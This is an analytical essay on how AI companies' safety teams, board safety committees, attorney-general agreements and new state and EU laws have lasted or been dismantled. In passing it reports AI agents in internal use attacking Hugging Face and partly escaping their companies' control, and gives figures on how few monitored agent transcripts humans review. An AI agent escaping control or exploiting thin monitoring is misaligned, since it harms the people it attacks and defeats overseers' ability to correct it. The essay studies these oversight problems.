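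Starting late did make each week of testing a more harmful delay for xAI, which former employees describe as always trying to catch up. But it still had the means to test. It could adapt frameworks that rivals had published, it could afford to hire their researchers, and it began recruiting safety staff as soon as the scandal made that urgent. Anthropic had safety researchers from its first year, when it had far less money than xAI had in 2025.

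Musk's preferences therefore explain xAI's thin safety staffing better than its late start does, and they may partly explain the late start too. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and did not found a competitor until ChatGPT had shown how much there was to win. Brockman testified that Musk saw no point in caution unless his rivals were cautious too. A founder who holds that view and starts from behind will tend to put off safety work until he is ahead.

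## Board committees, agreements with regulators, and laws

Altman and Chen could rearrange OpenAI's safety teams twice in about four months because nobody outside management had to agree. They could not have done the same to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, or changed the duties that governments have placed on large AI developers.

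### From Altman's committee to an independent one

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after the company disbanded Superalignment. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Several of the company's technical leaders were also members. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and recommend improvements to the full board, so Altman was helping to judge procedures he was responsible for.

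In August, OpenAI added Zico Kolter to the group. He runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how well AI models withstand attack. The following month, the company turned the group into an independent "Board oversight committee" that could delay a model's launch over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman left and Kolter became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. All four also sat on OpenAI's board, so the committee was independent of the company's managers but not of the board.

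### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could review the plan because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in that state. She acted on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had similar authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets there. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for a series of written commitments from OpenAI. Under the revised plan, the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit.

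The founders' decision to set up a charity in 2015 therefore gave two states a say over model releases ten years later. No attorney general had comparable power over Google or Meta. This early choice clearly restricted later managers, but it lasted because of charity law, without the self-reinforcing benefits that path dependence requires.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers in the most detail.

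| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever its directors receive | Whether staff must tell the committee about incidents that never reach the board |
| Releases | The committee may require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether anyone can appeal |
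| Other safety decisions | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" | Which decisions count, since OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Staff and resources | The company supplies what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge | How much of this goes to the committee |
| Changes | The nonprofit must warn California before any material change to the committee's authority | How far in advance, and whether California can refuse |

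Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The memorandum supports his account, because it relies on a board resolution from September 2024. But the agreements made those powers harder for OpenAI to take away. Before them, the board could have abolished the committee without telling any government. OpenAI would now have to tell California first, and the state could go to court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

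The membership has less protection. The chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board, but the memorandum sets no such condition for the other members. The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, could presumably replace them with directors less inclined to delay a launch.

OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who opposed the original plan, thought this the most important concession. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, though still contrary to the charity's purpose. A director may no longer approve a risky release to spare investors the cost of a delay. But because the mission is to ensure that AGI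 benefits humanity, a director may still argue that a delay would help a less careful rival build it first. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### The committee in 2026

In late 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a model, according to UNB. In May 2026 he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that the committee's requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The coalition could not find out which models he meant, or when or why the committee acted.

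Two delays are good evidence that the committee can affect a launch, but weaker evidence that it could stop one Altman was determined to make, because he apparently didn't resist either delay.

The attack on Hugging Face that July exposed a different limit on the committee's power. Its clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the attack. The memorandum also covers "model development", so the committee could probably have demanded better safeguards for the test if someone had told it about the agents' message board. No public evidence shows whether anyone did. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

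TechCrunch reported in September, according to a Ukrainian version on InternetUA, that the committee had the final say on releasing models such as Astra and that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents. Outsiders therefore can't tell what questions the committee asked before OpenAI released a model with Critical hacking ability, though Kolter's silence doesn't mean that the committee was idle.

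The committee gained a second technical expert on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation (the renamed nonprofit) appointed Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment lead and Anthropic trustee. He still advises the US government's AI standards centre, but because of the appointment he will no longer take part in any of its model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose him. The memorandum required one more director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline.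 But the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

### Publishing, reporting, assigning and auditing

The attorneys general made an agreement with one company, while the newer laws apply to every developer above a certain size. The laws impose several requirements, each of which creates a different kind of work inside a company.

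| Duty | Where it applies | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Someone to write the framework and keep it up to date |
| Report serious incidents | California, normally within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours | Someone who can recognise an incident and has authority to report it |
| Assign responsibility for serious risks | The European Union's code of practice | Identified people at several levels, with the resources to do the job |
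| Undergo an independent audit | Illinois, every year from 2028 | Records that an outsider can check |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that will put it into effect, but the company chooses those practices. It could rely on a separate team, staff inside the research groups or a committee of executives.

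SB 53 also requires a large developer to let staff who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and its responses with its directors every quarter. This less noticed rule may matter more for a board because it gives directors information that a manager might otherwise have kept from them. Quarterly reports would still have been too slow for the Hugging Face attack, which took place within about two months of the first post on the agents' message board.

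New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law requires a company to keep a particular safety team.

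The European code sets the most detailed expectations for companies' internal structure. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code asks signatories to divide up responsibility for overseeing how serious risks are handled, managing those risks, monitoring how well they are managed, and independently checking that this management is adequate. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

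The code describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. A board committee is responsible for oversight, and the heads of research and product manage the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, is responsible for monitoring.

OpenAI's merger of safety and research fits the second of these jobs but not the third. Mia Glaese and Mark Chen both run research, so neither could do the monitoring under this arrangement. OpenAI could meet the condition by giving that job to another executive, without moving any testers out of Glaese's division. The code also allows other arrangements if the company can show that they work.

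These AI laws could impose much more specific duties. European privacy law, for example, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management and may not be dismissed for doing the job. None of the AI laws requires an equivalent post.

### Do legal duties make structures last?

Supporters of legislation can point to several documents that lasted because a law required them. Even xAI, which has very few safety staff, updated its framework in time for SB 53. Executives can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, but abandoning a required framework may lead the attorney general to take action against the company.

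But a company that is legally bound by its own safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker. It omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level, and it omits the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging risks and safeguards. In the new framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input on its tests.

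If that comparison is right, SB 53 protects the existence of a framework at OpenAI much better than it protects the people or the strictest rules behind it. OpenAI could disband the advisory group without violating the legal version of the framework. But the company still says it also follows the older framework, and it did slow its work on Astra, so the promises missing from the legal version still have some force.

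The first public dispute over SB 53 also concerned a company's own rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The law requires each developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself, so vague wording in the framework makes a violation harder to prove.

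The reporting duty also has a gap. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified, since nobody was hurt and it grew out of a hacking test. After the attack, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

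A more basic objection is that a committee can outlast the staff who inform it. Kolter told the jury in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and he listed separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, as Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom. Within five months OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, divided up the preparedness work and fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three sent their open letter to Kolter's committee, among others, because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

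The committee kept the same powers throughout. But its members are part-time directors who can't test a model for biological-weapons risks themselves, and they will probably approve the model if nobody looks for a danger. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

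The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to reasonable support and lets the nonprofit's board settle any dispute over how much it needs. It does not mention staff for the committee, so *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the terms when it says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The board could still ask for a few full-time analysts now under the right to support, and if it has not, the reason is its own priorities rather than the agreement.

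A lasting duty gives a company a reason to keep the staff who carry it out. If the committee won't approve a launch until it has seen certain test results, a manager who cuts the testers delays their own product. Kolter's account of launches that waited for more data suggests that this happens. Microsoft likewise kept people to read its impact assessments after it closed the team that only gave advice.

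This reply is convincing about release testing, but it doesn't show that the testers will be independent. A manager can satisfy the committee with staff who report to the head of research and depend on that person for promotion. A duty tied to releases also creates little demand for people to watch training runs, where OpenAI's trouble began in 2026.

Audits might make oversight more independent, because an auditor can ask for the original test results as well as the executives' summary. Until the Illinois requirement begins, most outside checking depends on a company's permission. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that people from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be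 enough* (2026)). Nobody yet knows whether auditors in Illinois will get more access than these assessors.

The committee may face a harder test before then, because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. Under the present terms, the nonprofit would still appoint the company's directors, but many more people would lose money whenever Kolter's committee delayed a model.

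## The cases compared

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, while DeepMind's technical safety team has existed for about ten years. The table shows each team's lifetime in full months, from its announcement to its closure or break-up, with a range where only the founding year is public. A dash means the answer is unknown or does not apply.

| Team | Dates | Months | Did the leader leave first? | Stated reason | Reported reason | Where the work went |
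|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 | Yes, both leaders | Closer integration with research | Disputes over chips and priorities | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | About 68 with its predecessors | Left as it closed | — | Its head's role had shrunk | Mission Alignment and other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | 16 | No, changed jobs | Routine reorganisation | — | Other teams and a two-person futurist office |
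| OpenAI, Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2026 (disputed) | 33 | No, changed jobs | Closer integration with research | Streamlining before a stock listing | Three subject leads under the head of safety |
| Google, Ethical AI | 2017 to February 2021, when it had lost both leaders | 37–49 | Google removed both | A resignation and a breach of document rules | Dispute over a critical paper | A larger responsible-AI group |
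| Google, Responsible Innovation | Divided early 2024 | — | Yes | — | — | Mostly trust and safety |
| Google DeepMind, responsibility team | Moved September 2026 | — | — | Bringing responsibility teams together | — | Global affairs division |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | By 2020 to March 2023 | 26 or more | — | More of the work in product groups | Pressure to ship OpenAI's models | Product groups |
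| Meta, Responsible Innovation | 2018 to September 2022 | 44–56 | — | Aims would continue elsewhere | Cost-cutting | Dispersed |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 to November 2023 | 46–58 | — | Putting staff beside product engineers | Turn to generative AI | Generative AI and infrastructure groups |
| xAI, safety team | By 2025 to early 2026 (disputed) | — | Yes | Safety is everyone's job | Priority on speed | — |
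| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 2016 to now | 119 or more | Two leaders left and it continued | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, interpretability | 2021 to now | About 70 | No | — | — | — |
| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | 2019 to now | 83 or more | — | — | — | — |

Some of these lifetimes depend on how one counts. Superalignment ran from 5 July 2023 to the middle of May 2024, and Mission Alignment from 25 September 2024 to early February 2026, so their lifetimes are fairly certain. Preparedness lasted 33 months if it ended in July 2026, as the Financial Times reported. OpenAI denies that it ended, and if that is right, the team is 37 months old. AGI Readiness was a new name for an older policy team, and its 68 months are counted from the staged release of GPT-2 in February 2019.

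OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta explained four of the closures in nearly the same way, saying that safety staff would work more closely with the people building models or products. The reported reasons vary much more. The Next Web linked the changes at Preparedness to OpenAI's coming stock listing and noted that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests", though it did not report him describing safety work that way. Because the companies gave similar explanations in such different circumstances, those explanations do little to show why a particular team closed.

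A leader left first in only three of the eleven cases in which a team was closed, broken up or transferred. In four other cases, Google removed the leaders of its Ethical AI team, Brundage left as AGI Readiness closed, and the heads of Mission Alignment and Preparedness took other jobs at OpenAI. The order of events is not public for the remaining four teams.

The sample is small, with fourteen teams at six companies, and the cases aren't independent because some of the same people appear in several of them. Leike, for example, worked on safety at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Reporters also write far more about break-ups than about quiet years, so the split between eleven disrupted teams and three stable ones doesn't show how often safety teams fail.

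A company can even close a safety team while adding safety work, as OpenAI did in late 2023. It gave up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, who had stepped down in July. It replaced his division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a summary of a report in The Information.

### What lasted

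Teams that only gave advice have done badly. OpenAI closed two, and Microsoft and Meta closed one each. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) helps explain why. Its 26 interviewees, who had recently worked on AI ethics at US technology companies, had little authority over products, so they attached their work to things that product teams already had to do, such as release procedures and documentation. They also learned to present ethical problems as legal risks or product defects. This often worked, but it left them with little to say about harms that were neither.

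Brundage's teams at OpenAI fit this account well, since the work they had tied to launches continued after the teams ended. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an exception among advisory bodies. It can only make recommendations, but it has lasted nearly three years, probably because the Preparedness Framework gives it a role in release decisions.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible-AI work. Deng and colleagues found that the work had become more professional and routine since 2019, but that training was limited and support from employers uneven. Two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies cover responsible-AI staff much better than alignment researchers. Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows organisations over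 time, which a proper test of path dependence would also need. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft.

Safety testing has lasted better than the teams that did it. OpenAI kept its catastrophic-risk tests after dividing Preparedness, and Google still has chemical and biological testers, although they now work in its lobbying division. But Meta's plan to replace most human reviews with a questionnaire suggests that a test can survive in a weaker form.

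Long-range research doesn't fit the pattern. DeepMind's technical team is among the oldest in the industry, and Anthropic's interpretability team has kept its leader since the company began. Both had senior sponsors who stayed for years, and DeepMind's team also had enough computing power. Because no launch depends on long-range research, it would be expected to be as vulnerable as advisory work, as it was at OpenAI.

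Written frameworks have been durable, partly because they take little effort to keep. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and more than half of the frameworks had appeared that year. Their strictest promises did not last as long. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, less time than Preparedness did, and OpenAI's promise to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled lasted about 16 months. OpenAI's Charter clause on helping a rival remained for eight years, but OpenAI never had to act on it.

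The same report cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. Watermarking rarely delays a product, whereas serious security is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how well the frameworks work and notes that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

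Boards and outside panels have lasted when someone other than the company's managers could object to their removal. Google was able to abolish its outside ethics council after nine days because nobody could stop it. Two attorneys general now back OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but at 30 months old, it has not yet lasted as long as Preparedness did.

The committee's legal protection does not extend to the staff below it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), "no accountability mechanism was triggered" when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024. OpenAI has since agreed to warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement apparently would not have required a warning before OpenAI divided Preparedness.

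### Staff numbers and turnover

Counting people gives a different picture from counting teams. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026), roughly estimates the number of full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The total was about 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4 per cent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, the same number that Kolter gave the jury in May 2026. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees that spring, so about 4.4 per cent of its staff worked in safety.

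Kokotajlo had counted only about 16 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024. Comparing his figure with Olson's can't show growth, because his covers a much narrower kind of work and, as Mentat points out, hers has no clear definition. Even so, OpenAI may well have more safety staff now than when Superalignment existed, though a headcount can't show whether those people can delay anything.

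Figures on retention cover all kinds of staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, checked whether people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a comparison by the data company Zeki of hires and departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

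| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

DeepMind had about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, and that ratio has since fallen quickly. But its technical safety team grew fast in 2023 and 2024 and was still hiring in July 2026, so a company's overall turnover is a poor guide to the health of its safety teams. Zeki also relied on public information and left out managers, who account for most of the departures described in these teams' histories.

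### Experts who leave for a rival

A few departures could do lasting damage if the experts who leave gather at a competitor and attract others. Experts from OpenAI have gathered at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, Leike and Schulman followed in 2024, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers moving there. In SignalFire's data, about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to one, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

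Those ratios partly reflect the companies' sizes. Suppose one company has 1,000 engineers, another has 250, and 4 per cent of each company's engineers move to the other. The larger company loses 40 people and gains 10, a ratio of four to one, although engineers at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire thought some of the movement was unsurprising, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

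Safety experts plausibly caused others to follow them, but this is unproven. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic recruit, and TechRepublic noted that Amodei would not match Meta's highest salaries, so money can't be the only attraction. But Zeki found that 25 per cent of people who had recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic and 21 per cent to Meta, whose reputation for safety is much weaker. Neither company's data separate safety researchers from other engineers.

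People have also moved in other directions. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months, and Scandinaro left it to run Preparedness at OpenAI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that drew 159 million views and brought the risk of human extinction to wide attention. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems at OpenAI, was reportedly returning there from the start-up Thinking Machines to work on AI that improves itself (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

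Because safety staff move between companies, OpenAI is unlikely to face a permanent shortage of them. It hired Leike to lead its alignment team within weeks of the 2020 departures, and Schulman took over the alignment work when Leike left in 2024. People who already know a company's models and have its executives' trust are harder to replace.

### Closures and the next team

Repeated closures could also make each new team harder to staff and easier to ignore. The best evidence on how this might happen comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people focused on responsible AI. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

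The interviewees described three obstacles. Launch dates took priority, the results of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics that decided promotions, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on. One intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. The ethics staff had little formal power, so they relied on knowing which engineers would listen, and a reorganisation can destroy that knowledge even if nobody loses their job.

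Speaking up was also risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to raise the alarm about a launch without any protection. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their companies. Of the six who replied, only one had. Six replies are too few to prove anything, but a team so little known would lose much of its influence if it changed managers and had to introduce itself again.

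Damage to trust is plausible at the frontier labs. Kokotajlo said people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", according to Fortune (2024), and The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, wrote that repeated reshuffles had frustrated OpenAI's staff. But most of Ali's interviewees worked on fairness and similar subjects at large technology companies, before ChatGPT's success changed the industry.

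The claim about hiring is so far unsupported. Ball was happy to start a new advisory team at OpenAI in July 2026, and Christiano joined its nonprofit board that September even though he considers the risks grave. OpenAI's Preparedness team had no publicly named head for ten months. Candidates may have refused the job, or OpenAI may not have looked for anyone. Records of rejected offers would help settle this, but no company has published any.

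Safety tests have still affected launches since the closures. OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October 2026 after the model failed the company's safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). That was two months after OpenAI divided Preparedness. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned the same week the launch was shelved because he thought the company was moving too fast to take enough care. A company can respect a failed test and still leave too little time to look for problems that its tests miss.

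### Checks built around launches

The third possible mechanism is the best documented. OpenAI and Microsoft designed their joint review in 2021 around releases, and later safeguards were often tied to releases too. A launch has a date, a responsible manager and a document that someone must sign, so safety staff with little authority had good reason to attach their work to it, as Ahlawat and colleagues found. Each added safeguard then made it more natural to attach the next one to a launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the frameworks as plans for testing and controlling models "before deployment".

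By 2026 much of the danger arose before models were released. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research, describes a series of incidents that year in which companies partly lost control of AI agents. The incidents all began with models in internal use and involved all the leading companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

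People read very few of these agents' transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Staff review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or at most one in every million transcripts overall.

If each transcript took ten minutes, reading 50 million a week would occupy more than 200,000 people full time. Any company would therefore have to rely mainly on software, so this tiny share doesn't prove neglect. It is more worrying that companies disclose such figures voluntarily and each in its own way, whereas a model's public release usually comes with a system card. Apollo tests models for a living and wants governments to require more disclosure, but the figures come from the companies themselves.

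Google had started to change this before the incidents. Since September 2025, its framework has required an internal review of certain dangerous models before large-scale internal use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that rule but gives Google's framework only 12 per cent for safety culture, partly because it found few substantial commitments from the company's leadership. A written rule for internal use was therefore feasible even at a company whose framework scored poorly in other areas.

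### Testing for path dependence

Four arrangements might qualify as path-dependent under the strict definition.

| Arrangement | Early choice made for other reasons | Self-reinforcing mechanism | Outlasted its original reason | Known alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reporting lines | Yes | None found | No, they change often | Yes |
| Safety experts at Anthropic | Partly, a quarrel at OpenAI | Plausible | Yes | Yes |
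| DeepMind inside Google | Doubtful | Growing dependence on each other | Yes | Yes, a separate legal structure |
| Checks built around launches | Yes | Documented | Yes, until 2026 at OpenAI | Yes |

OpenAI's reporting lines are weak evidence that early choices constrained later oversight, because the company keeps redrawing them. The concentration of experts at Anthropic is stronger evidence, but the feedback this explanation depends on is unproven, and OpenAI could still recruit experts. DeepMind's dependence on Google became harder to undo each year. However, its founders saw the danger when they sold the company and tried to prevent it, and Google may simply have used its power as owner.

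Launch-based checks come closest to lock-in. They persisted after unreleased models could also do much harm, even though OpenAI's 2023 framework had already offered an alternative. The company extended its monitoring only after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits David's view that leaving a lock-in takes an outside shock. But it made the change within weeks, so the lock-in was weak. The agents' attack also showed that the old practice could be harmful even though it was fairly easy to change.

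All the leading companies had similar incidents. If each company's own early choices were to blame, companies with different histories should have had different weaknesses. The companies may have copied one another's launch-based frameworks, in which case early choices shaped oversight across the industry. Or ordinary commercial pressure may have led them all to watch releases most closely, because releases bring in customers and public attention.

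Commercial pressure explains well why companies weakened their written promises. OpenAI and Anthropic began with different structures, but both loosened their frameworks and both cited competitors. Commercial pressure explains poorly how companies arranged their teams, because they made different changes while facing much the same competition. Between March and September 2026, Anthropic separated its testers from its lobbyists, OpenAI put its safety teams under research, and Google moved some of its testers into the division that does its lobbying.

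Individual leaders account for more of those differences. Hassabis and Legg protected DeepMind's technical team, Anthropic's founders are still in charge, and Musk wanted a very small staff at xAI. This explanation also has limits, since Preparedness continued through two changes of head and a long vacancy. Leaders seem to matter most where no rule requires safety work.

Routine reorganisation remains the hardest explanation to rule out, because the histories of ordinary teams are mostly missing. Twelve executives, most of them outside safety, had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. DeepMind's AlphaFold team, whose protein-structure program won a Nobel Prize, is one of the few ordinary teams available for comparison. Of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold's second version, 13 (45 per cent) have left, and DeepMind reassigned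 most of the original authors in the year to July 2026, as Nolan reports.

By Obsolete's rough count, 83 per cent of the OpenAI authors of Brundage's policy papers had left within about five years, nearly twice the AlphaFold figure. But OpenAI generally has higher turnover than DeepMind. A fair comparison would follow OpenAI's safety researchers and its other researchers from the same year, but nobody outside the company has the records for this.
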